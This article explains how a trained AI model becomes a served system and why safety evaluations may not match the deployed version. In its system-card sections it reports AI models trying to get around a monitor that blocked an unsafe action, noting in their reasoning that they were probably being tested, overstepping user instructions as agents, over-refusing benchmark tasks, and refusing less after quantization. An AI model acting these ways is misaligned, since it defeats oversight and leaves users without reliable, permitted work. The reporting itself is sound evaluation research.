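# The release pipeline between a trained AI model and the model users get

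## What happens to a model between the end of training and a user's request?

The release pipeline of an AI model is the chain of people, programs and machines that turns the result of training into something users can query or download. Training a large language model produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Before users can converse with it, engineers convert it to another file format, usually compress it, package it with several smaller files and load it onto servers, where other software controls which requests reach it and which instructions accompany them. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that runs language models at the Chinese company Alibaba and notes that a published checkpoint "does not by itself constitute a production-ready service".

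Developers and outside testers evaluate models before release, for example to measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Each evaluation covers one version of the model in one setup, but users may get a different version or setup. The work between evaluation and release is mostly routine engineering, and nearly every piece of it can change how the model behaves.

An artifact is the specific set of files that a pipeline step produces, such as a compressed weight file with its settings. Engineers tell artifacts apart by computing a hash, a short value derived from every bit of a file. In practice, changing one bit changes the hash, so two people who get the same hash have the same file. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a particular hash. When Google proposed signing models in 2023, it said this would assure users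 that they have the exact model its trainer uploaded. That assurance is useful but limited, because, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out, a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but gives no information about the process that produced it.

### From checkpoint to package

Developers save many checkpoints during training, so somebody has to pick one to release. The last is the obvious candidate, but teams also blend several. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), on a family of open models, reports experiments with averaging the last few checkpoints, which produces a set of weights that never existed during training. A team can also depart from its own selection rule. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech-recognition project whose rule for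 new releases is to promote the checkpoint with the fewest word errors on validation data. For an earlier model, in the Dholuo language, the team deployed the final export of the training run instead of a slightly better checkpoint. The published test scores still apply to the model in use because the team tested the same file it deployed, but they would not have applied if someone had later swapped in the better checkpoint.

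The next step is format conversion. *AdNanny* (2026), about a model for advertising tasks, describes converting checkpoints from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for training and then back again. The public files hold one long list of named blocks of numbers, typically at 8-bit precision. The training software required 16-bit numbers in blocks with different names, split so that each processor in a 248-GPU cluster received only its own share. After training, a program merged the pieces back into the public format for serving. Cesarano and Monperrus note that conversion, unlike training, typically gives the same output for the same input. Anyone with Larch's original checkpoint and the conversion program can therefore redo the step and compare hashes.

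Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, in effect by rounding them, so the model runs faster and uses less memory. Larch fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35, plus some overhead, at 4 bits. According to *QATFactory* (2026), an export tool writes the low-bit values, the scale factors needed to interpret them, and metadata, all in the layout of one particular inference engine, the program that runs the model. The new file often keeps the old name. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* presents models released in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, a 4-bit floating-point version and several integer versions, so a tester who reports a score for "Apertus" also needs to say which version was tested. Cesarano and Monperrus add that quantization can measurably reduce accuracy, especially on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning.

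Compilation translates the model's operations into instructions for one type of chip. A large provider may compile the same model for several types. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says it serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and that each needs its own optimizations (quoted in Willison, 2025). A compiled program may be a separate file with its own hash, and compilation leaves the original weight file unchanged.

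Larch also needs files other than its weights. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, called tokens, that the model can process. A chat template turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads. Guo and colleagues list the usual contents of a model release as a checkpoint, a configuration, a tokenizer and reference code. These extra files are small but important. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that learned to request outside tools in one syntax while the serving software expected another, so every tool request fails in production even though the weights are fine. Packages can also contain executable code, and Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos warn in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) that malicious code can run as soon as someone loads the model.

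The finished package goes into a registry, a storage service that keeps versions of models and lets people download them by name. A name doesn't reliably identify one file, because its owner can point it at another. Tan and colleagues therefore want developers to attach claims about a model to the hash of the exact file, but they find that developers rarely do. Such claims include which data went into the model and which security scans it passed.

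### From registry to answer

Larch, like most modern software, uses automated deployment. A continuous integration (CI) runner automatically builds, tests or publishes software whenever its source changes. The runner needs credentials to do this, and Cesarano and Monperrus stress how many, because a single CI system may build the server software, publish code packages, export checkpoints and update the settings of live servers. Anyone who controls that system can interfere with most of the pipeline at once.

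Careful operators check models along this route. At Alibaba, a model passes through six states. It starts as available and becomes correctness-ready when its outputs match those of the reference code closely enough. It must then meet speed targets, connect to the surrounding services, and handle a restricted share of real traffic before it counts as production-ready. When Guo and colleagues change the engine itself, they compare the old and new versions' error rates, abnormal outputs, delays and resource use during a limited rollout, and can go back if something gets worse. These are serious reliability checks, but none of the six states requires a safety evaluation, so a change that left Larch fast, stable and slightly more willing to help a poisoner could pass them all.

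When a user sends a question to Alibaba's system, a front-end program converts the text to tokens, a coordinating program picks a server based on load and what that server already holds in memory, and the server generates the answer one token at a time. This routing chooses among copies of one model, but routing can also choose between different models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran separate AI classifiers alongside the model to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifiers flag. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, and it tells users when it does. An evaluation of Fable 5's weights alone therefore doesn't measure the answers users get to flagged requests.

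The operator places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and this can greatly affect the model's response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on the claude.ai website with a near-final version of the production system prompt. Harmful responses fell from about one in 19 to about one in 210 with the weights unchanged. Neither figure includes the effect of the further safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

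The last step is to apply the sampling settings. At each position in the answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the settings determine how the software picks one. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of models as assistants in transit kiosks, shows how easily the setup can distort a comparison. Under the same configuration, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 3.60 points below the older Qwen3.5. Allowing more tokens cut the gap to 1.88 points, and using each model's best configuration cut it to 0.88. The setup therefore accounted for roughly 2.7 points of the apparent decline, partly because Qwen3.8 sometimes fell into repetition loops when the software always picked the most likely token.

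The served system consists of the weights, system prompt, filters, routing, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems, calls much the same thing a "configured system" and adds tools, permissions and memory. The table shows what happens to Larch at each step.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what can change it | Weight file's hash |
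|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of checkpoint | Saved checkpoints | One checkpoint, or an average of several | Training team | Fixed here; another choice gives another hash |
| Format conversion | Checkpoint | Weights in a new layout | Engineers, conversion programs | Changes |
| Quantization | Weights at full precision | Smaller, rounded weights | Developer, host, anyone who downloads | Changes |
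| Compilation | Weights and model code | Program for one type of chip | Engineers, compiler and driver updates | Same; a compiled file has its own hash |
| Packaging | Weights, tokenizer, chat template, settings | Package ready to load | Release team, anyone who republishes it | Same if the extras are separate files; changes if they sit inside the weight file |
| Registry | Package | Stored version under a name | Registry operator, account holders | Same, but the name can move to another file |
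| Automated deployment | Package, serving software | Running servers | CI runner, operations staff | Same, but servers may load another file |
| Routing | User's request | Request at one server and one model | Operations staff, load, classifiers | Same, but other weights may answer |
| System prompt | Instructions and user's message | Text the model reads | Operator, application builders | Same |
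| Filters | Request or draft answer | Passed, blocked or redirected text | Safety team, classifier updates | Same |
| Sampling settings | Probabilities for the next token | Chosen token | Operator, sometimes the user | Same |

An auditor who checks only the hash of a model's weight file can't tell whether the model's behavior has changed. Suppose Larch's developer deletes a paragraph of safety instructions from the system prompt. The model may now answer requests that it used to refuse, but the auditor would miss the change because the hash stays the same. If a colleague then quantizes the weights from 16 bits to 8 so carefully that no user can tell the difference, the hash changes and the auditor would raise a needless alarm.

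### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Models reach users by two routes, which differ in who controls the steps above. With a hosted service, users send text to an operator's computers and get text back. They never receive the weight file, so they cannot compute its hash. The operator can also change any part of the served system between requests.

A company can host a model that another company developed. Its customers then depend on the developer for the weights and on the host for nearly everything else. Alibaba's engine runs about 100 models, including some from DeepSeek and other outside companies, and Alibaba's engineers partly rewrite the code for them. Guo and colleagues count 19,749 changed lines for initial DeepSeek-V4 support in the part of the engine that handles the model's own computation, and 5,207 in the shared serving software. Alibaba's own Qwen3.5 took 884 changed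 lines in the first part and 2 in the second.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) warns that a third-party host may serve a quantized, modified or substituted model while claiming it is equivalent to the original. Hosts differ even without such a substitution. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) put short questions to many models at temperature 0, the setting at which software always picks the most likely token. Within a single provider, 90.4% of the combinations of model and question gave the same answer every time. Across providers the share fell to 84.5%, because different deployments of the same model sometimes gave different answers, each consistently. The gap is modest and the answers were only one token long, but it still means that test results from one host do not fully apply to another.

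Downloaded weights reverse much of this. A user who downloads Larch can compute the file's hash, compare it with the one the developer published, and keep the file for years without anyone altering it remotely. But the user is now the operator, who picks the quantized version, the inference engine, the system prompt and the sampling settings, and can leave out filters. Classifiers that run as separate programs on the developer's servers do not come with the download. So the downloader can be surer than any website visitor about which weights are running, but may be running a served system that the developer never tested.

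### Error, attack and misuse of access

Security specialists distinguish integrity from secrecy. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise how an AI system behaves. Secrecy, or confidentiality, means keeping the weights and other sensitive information from unauthorized people. A thief who copies Larch's weights breaches secrecy, but users still get the model the developer tested. Someone can breach integrity without stealing any data, by replacing the weights on the server. Openly published models have no secret weights to protect, but they need integrity as much as any other model.

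An authorized, well-meant update does not breach integrity in this sense, but it can still make the model in use differ from the one that was tested. Ristea and Mavroudis start from this ordinary case, in which providers change weights, prompts, filters and routing as part of normal maintenance while keeping the same public name. An earlier evaluation may then no longer describe the system behind that name. Unintended and unauthorized changes have three causes, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

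Unintentional errors are the best-documented reason that the model users get can differ from the trained one. In 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults, which InfoQ (2025) summarized. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for several days. A hidden bug in a chip compiler affected a fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. The symptoms varied by hardware platform, so no single cause was apparent from users' reports. Checking the weight file's hash would not have detected any of these faults, because they were in routing, server settings and compilation.

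Outside attackers can enter the pipeline at many points. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulls in 11,508 further packages, about 392 million lines of code in total. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to get into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models. They published a release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines of those who installed it. Signing did not protect users, because a legitimate build system can put a valid signature on malicious software. The case shows that outsiders can reach the systems that publish AI software, though it is not evidence that anyone altered a model.

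The remaining cause is misuse of legitimate access. An employee with permission to deploy models could swap Larch's weights or its system prompt without breaking into anything, and a signature would not stop an employee who is entitled to sign. Banerjee and Aarne judge insider attacks on integrity to be moderately likely, based on motive and opportunity. They count senior executives, who can often override security controls, as insiders, and they list AI agents with internal access and goals of their own as a separate threat. They recommend requiring several people to approve each deployment, having someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and periodically checking the weights on live servers against a reference hash.

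These categories overlap in practice. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee, and an outsider with a stolen password looks like an employee. The difference between accidental and deliberate changes still matters to a tester. Ordinary regression tests have a fair chance of catching an accidental error because nobody is trying to hide it. But someone who changes a system on purpose can tune the new version to give the old answers to the questions testers are likely to ask, which is why Ristea and Mavroudis treat this case separately.

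### The link between a test and a served system

Suppose Larch's developer announces that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests. Ristea and Mavroudis would split that into two claims: that some configuration got this result when tested, and that people who use Larch today are reaching that configuration. The developer may have run a flawless test on the 16-bit checkpoint with the production system prompt. But a customer of a third-party host learns very little from the result, because the host serves the 4-bit version with no system prompt.

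An evaluation of artifact A supports a claim about served system B only if something links A to B, though the two need not be identical. For example, if the quantization step is repeatable, an outsider with the original checkpoint can run it again and confirm that the smaller file came from the tested one. This doesn't show that the smaller model still refuses the same requests, which would take either a new test or a good argument that the rounding could not have affected its refusals. A new system prompt, chip or filter also requires a new test or such an argument.

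## Which version of a model do safety evaluations test?

Most large AI companies publish detailed safety results for their models, but outsiders usually can't confirm that the version tested is the one they use. Some results come from versions that ordinary users can't access, often for good reasons.

Ristea and Mavroudis split a test result into a substantive claim about some configuration and a referential claim about what later users reach. Either can be false while the other is true. If the testers of Larch, an imaginary model, graded its answers incorrectly, the substantive claim is wrong even if every user gets exactly the system they tested. If they graded the answers correctly but the system has since changed, only the referential claim is wrong.

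### Bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim bound if the name in it keeps leading to the same system for everyone who needs to rely on the claim. In symbols, i is an identifier, such as a model name, and r is the resolution, meaning whatever leads from a name to an actual configuration. So r(i) is the configuration behind the name, or ⊥ if the name leads nowhere. The context C is the set of times, places and users for which people want to use the claim. The resolution is stable, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. A claim about i is bound for C when

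stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥

Suppose a tester finds on August 1 that the model called "larch" refuses 99% of harmful requests, and on September 1 the developer gives that name to a new model. The tester's claim is about a single model during August, but not over any period that runs into September, because "larch" then refers to two models. A dated name such as "larch-0801" would avoid this, but only while the developer keeps the August model running. After that, the name refers to no available model, and nobody can repeat the test.

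The same problem exists in Git, a common tool for tracking versions of software. An alias for an AI model is like a Git branch name, which follows the newest code. A dated snapshot identifier is like a Git tag, which its owner can move but by convention doesn't. The identifier stays fixed only as long as the company keeps its word. A Git commit hash can't be moved, because Git computes it from the content.

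For a claim to help users, C also has to extend back to the test, and much safety testing happens before launch. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who gets early access to a model, certifies it, and then wants to know whether the public version is the one she certified. If the model's name isn't stable, she can't use it to tell. She can retest on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every session as possibly uncertified. Both are burdensome, and neither restores the assurance the certificate was supposed to provide.

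Outside researchers regularly find that the model behind a name has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) studies how long fairness audits of hosted models stay valid. Between two rounds of testing, Google replaced the model behind the name gemini-3.7-flash. Google documented the change, so the researchers could request the newer gemini-3.8-flash explicitly, but results under the old name no longer described the model it returned. With OpenAI, they could request the same dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in both waves of one study. Even dated names are less reliable than they look, though, because Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's own metadata kept changing under them.

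*DatalogBench* (2026), a test of how well models translate ordinary text into the logic language Datalog, shows what careful outside testers can record about which model they tested. For direct requests, the researchers saved the model identifier that each service returned, so they could see whether it matched the name they had requested. They also tested coding agents through the companies' command-line programs, which return no such identifier, so they attribute the agents' scores to a requested model name, "not to a verified build".

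### Two 2025 scores from unreleased versions

Two well-known disputes over mismatched versions involved scores for ability, not safety. In one of them, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, in April 2025. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score was high enough for second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement briefly mentioned this. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customized, and then ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

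In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test made of abstract visual puzzles, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of them, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 the following April. When the foundation tested it, the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and products, and that it used less computing.

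Both original scores were accurate for the versions tested, but they became misleading when people attached them to a name that referred to a different version. Users could download Llama 4 and compute the file's hash, but they had no published hash of the tested version to compare it with. Safety results could mislead in the same way. A company could tune an experimental version to refuse more harmful requests, publish its score, and then release a related version that refuses fewer.

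### What outsiders can trace

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can connect published safety results to the models companies serve. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve models from several developers. Its scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, model retirement and safety reports, plus four questions only for hosts.

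One person scored all nine companies, using public documents and ordinary access to each company's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to a model. A co-author then audited whether the evidence, which had more than 270 entries, justified the scores. This is weaker than having two people score independently. But whenever every company got a zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples, including in archived web pages. These shared zeros are therefore more trustworthy than the companies' totals, which ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37.

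| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
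| A way to match an API response to the tested artifact | 0 of 9 |

The companies test their models, and six of the nine also publish safety comparisons between successive versions, but they don't link the results to a version that customers can request. Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their main example because OpenAI documented it so thoroughly. Its forty-page system card, the report on tests and risks that a company publishes at launch, gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. But OpenAI didn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so even an auditor with the card and API access can't match them to a snapshot.

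Only Anthropic received credit for naming the version it tested, and that credit was partial. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model identifiers refers to one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic states that it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in its final released form. However, some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones with the safeguards removed, so they may not describe the model that customers can use.

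The score of zero for matching responses to tested artifacts depends on a strict standard. An Anthropic customer can read the model name in a response, find the system card for that name, and trust the company that the two match. Abraham and Bucknall give no credit for this, because the company fills in the name and nothing public proves that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the tested ones. Anthropic would arguably pass under a looser standard. The strict standard makes more sense if the concern is tampering, because a server with altered weights can return the same name as an unaltered one.

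Chatbot users can find out less than API users about which version of a model they are using. None of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot runs its chatbot at a given time. The model behind an API alias can also change many times. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

Hosts also introduce differences. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't have those filters. A test of harmful answers may therefore give different results on the two services, even though both serve the same GPT-5 model. Hosts can also keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September.

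Replicate and Together AI each do better than the other hosts in one respect. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same version months later. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, for example a 4-bit format called MXFP4 for OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss-120b. The other six hosts, including Groq, which serves the same model, don't disclose the precision they use.

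Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the missing links at other companies are a choice, not a technical limitation. That seems right for precision and for hashes of weights. It's less obvious for a company that surrounds its model with system prompts and classifiers and revises them often, since its records would have to cover those too. Replicate's customers, like those of any hosted service, still have to trust that the hash is right.

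All of this measures public disclosure, not what companies do internally. OpenAI could have a perfect private record linking every test to every server and still score zero on the strictest question. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. For some of the period, they couldn't get full access to Meta's API, which was still in preview or behind a waiting list, so Meta's last place partly reflects how little they could inspect.

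### System cards in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for new flagship models in the first days of September 2026. Anthropic's covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards in areas such as biology and is for vetted customers. The card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, and it notes throughout which of the two models was tested. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for this, but the claim is definite enough that it could be checked.

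In the card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards when it explains its choice of test versions, but it says customers get "more permissive safeguards". The Mythos used in some of the tests may therefore differ slightly from any version that people can use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much less specific about versions. OpenAI calls the model GPT-6 Astra throughout and gives no dated identifier, as with GPT-5. The card often describes a test's setup, and the setups vary a lot. The table lists some. Some of the tests come from three outside groups: Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses; Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models; and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

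| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What the testers used |
|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) | Model without the production safeguards |
| Deceiving users | Model without the standard developer prompt |
| Safety for users under 18 | Model with its protections for minors |
| Hidden malicious instructions (Gray Swan) | A checkpoint with safeguards enabled |
| Strategic deception and sabotage (Apollo Research) | A "near-final, representative version" |
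| Biological knowledge (SecureBio) | A pre-release checkpoint, with the production classifiers off |
| Refusing harmful biology requests (SecureBio) | A safeguarded configuration |

Readers can't check OpenAI's descriptions "near-final" and "representative", and they don't know what changed between Apollo's checkpoint and the release. Apollo also had only three days for testing, with access to the model's visible reasoning for two of them. It found that Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was probably in a test. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence in either direction, and an exact snapshot identifier wouldn't have changed that.

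Besides the pre-release checkpoint, SecureBio received a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual refusals, and two safeguarded configurations. This let it measure the model's knowledge separately from what the safeguards let through. In the safeguarded setup, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators different versions, such as one with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

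An older model's name can also refer to more than one version. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" can mean one version in its own system card and another in Astra's. The tests change too. In one test, a second AI model blocks an action as unsafe, and the tested model fails if it tries to get around the block. Sol failed 5% of the time in the original card and 7.3% in an appendix that OpenAI added on September 22, after slightly updating several of its tests. The revised test may explain the whole difference, but readers can't be sure, because the version of Sol may also have changed.

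### Tests without the safeguards

Testing a version that users can't get is sometimes right, because refusals hide ability. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, and used an expert baseline of 80% as its warning level. Astra scored 63.33%, below that level, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra's actual ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and a careful company should plan for the higher one.

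Attackers may jailbreak a model or steal its weights without the classifiers, so a company estimating the worst case needs to know what the model can do with no safeguards. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one autonomously, and the fully trained version kept refusing. The helpful-only result is more useful for judging danger because it should hold even if someone gets past the refusals.

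The later test of Mythos 5.1 was less reassuring because its helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, since the test seems to have become too easy and uses simulated people. In any case, the result provides almost no evidence about whether Fable 5.1, the public version, would help with such a campaign.

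If the unguarded version of a model can't do something dangerous, the guarded version probably can't either. If the unguarded version can, that doesn't show whether the guarded version can, so someone has to test the safeguards separately. The first inference needs some care, because a helpful-only version isn't always more capable. When OpenAI asked models to predict how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35. On a test about how viruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model scored 0.45. OpenAI reports the higher score in each case, which is sensible for estimating danger but means that the reported figures come from different versions.

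The other weak point is that users may get better tools than the testers had. On September 29 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run Astra continuously with their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI reran several of its earlier alignment tests in this setup and found a similar overall rate of severe misbehavior, 0.84%. It also found that moderate overstepping of the user's instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the agent had to handle ten intervening tasks instead of five, an effect the original tests of Astra could not have shown.

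The gap between a bare model's results and what users experience varies by model. OpenAI tested several models on workplace tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to ask the user's permission. Users get the policy by default.

| Model | Harmful or unauthorized outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

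The bare test is a decent guide to the default setup for Astra, but for Sol it overstates the problem by more than a factor of two. Nobody could have predicted this from the bare scores alone, so a company needs to run both versions if it wants to describe the product.

A model's safeguards also depend on who is using it and through which interface. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, an access program for vetted security workers, it completed 92%. Both groups use a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also doesn't apply its new monitoring for misaligned behavior to Astra in the older of its two main APIs, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, a claim about Astra's safeguards can be bound for one group of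 customers but unbound for all customers together.

Tests on a less guarded version of a model err on the safe side for harmful answers, since extra filters can only block more of them, but they can underestimate needless refusals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The public gets Fable 5.1, however, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses. A biology teacher using Fable may therefore be blocked more often than the Mythos result suggests.

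Independent testers have the opposite problem, because they often get only the product with its safeguards on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Claude Fable 5, cites evaluators who reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable answers. The system flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

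The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models in two ways. One used only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. This is better for judging Fable 5's weights, but it leaves out many of the science questions, so it isn't a fair sample of the exam. The other also included tasks where Opus 4.8 had contributed. This is closer to what a paying customer would get, but the score listed under Fable 5's name reflects the work of both models.

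## How do quantization and packaging change a model that has been tested?

Chat models that run on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the model that the developer evaluated. Often a third party made the copy with a single command. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable, and assume that it refuses the same requests as the original.

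### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight as a small whole number, along with a scale factor that converts the whole numbers back to approximate weights. For example, a 4-bit format can store the weights 0.12, -0.47, 0.90 and 0.31 as whole numbers from -7 to 7. The largest weight, 0.90, becomes 7, so the scale factor is 0.90/7, or about 0.129. The program divides each weight by this factor and rounds to the nearest whole number.

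| Original weight | Weight divided by step | Stored number | Value the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.129 | +0.009 |
| -0.47 | -3.66 | -4 | -0.514 | -0.044 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 2.41 | 2 | 0.257 | -0.053 |

The error is at most half a step, which is about 0.064 in this example. An 8-bit scale runs from -127 to 127, so the largest possible error is about 18 times smaller. The largest weight determines the step for all the others, so quantization tools divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale.

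These errors go in both directions and partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products, so average scores often barely move. Particular answers can still change if the model had two options nearly tied. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies this in reward models, which score candidate answers so that a program can pick the better one. Let m be the gap between two answers' scores before quantization, and σ the typical size of the error that rounding adds to the gap. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the preference flips is

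P(flip) = Φ(-|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one σ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a gap of three σ gives about 0.1%. In one set of tests the formula predicted too many flips, but it was right about where they happen: at least 95.7% of them had gaps under two σ.

Quantization can flip many of a model's decisions with little effect on its accuracy. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B acted as a judge, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of its decisions but raised its accuracy by just 0.07 percentage points, because 96 decisions went from wrong to right and 94 from right to wrong. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate adds the two kinds of change together, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them.

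The label "4-bit" covers many different model files. The 4-bit formats in Kaya's study take between 4.25 and 5.00 bits per weight once the scales are included. AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to guide the rounding, can also produce files that have exactly the same layout as those made by simple rounding but contain different numbers.

Names are even less reliable in GGUF, a single-file format commonly used to run models locally. Patodiya (2026) explains in *Broken on Arrival* that a GGUF level such as Q3_K_M refers to a mix of precisions across the model. Some files Patodiya examined had 2-bit or 3-bit names but used 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight, because the model's dimensions didn't fit the low-bit layout and the software substituted 4-bit types for much of the model.

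### Refusals after ordinary quantization

Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and an AI judge labeled what the model wrote next. The original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time, and its 4-bit version did so 24.2% of the time. In another test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of these at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

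Quantization made Qwen2.5-3B easier to misuse and Llama more cautious. The 4-bit Llama isn't better at recognizing harm, though, because it also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks. The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect is uncertain. When Kaya labeled a sample of the replies by hand, the increase was 19.4 percentage points (confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2.

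Kaya then tried other errors of the same size. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated effect. The changes therefore seem to come from the specific errors that one tool makes on one model, which would explain why earlier studies of other models and tools disagree. Applying the errors to Llama at half their size left its predictions of ordinary text almost unchanged, but already reduced the share of jailbreaks it complied with by 5.8 percentage points.

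*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger effects. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, a pattern Kadadekar calls "hidden danger". In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the main quality score, which measures similarity to a reference answer, rose by 8.

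| Format | Versions tested | Hidden-danger cases | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
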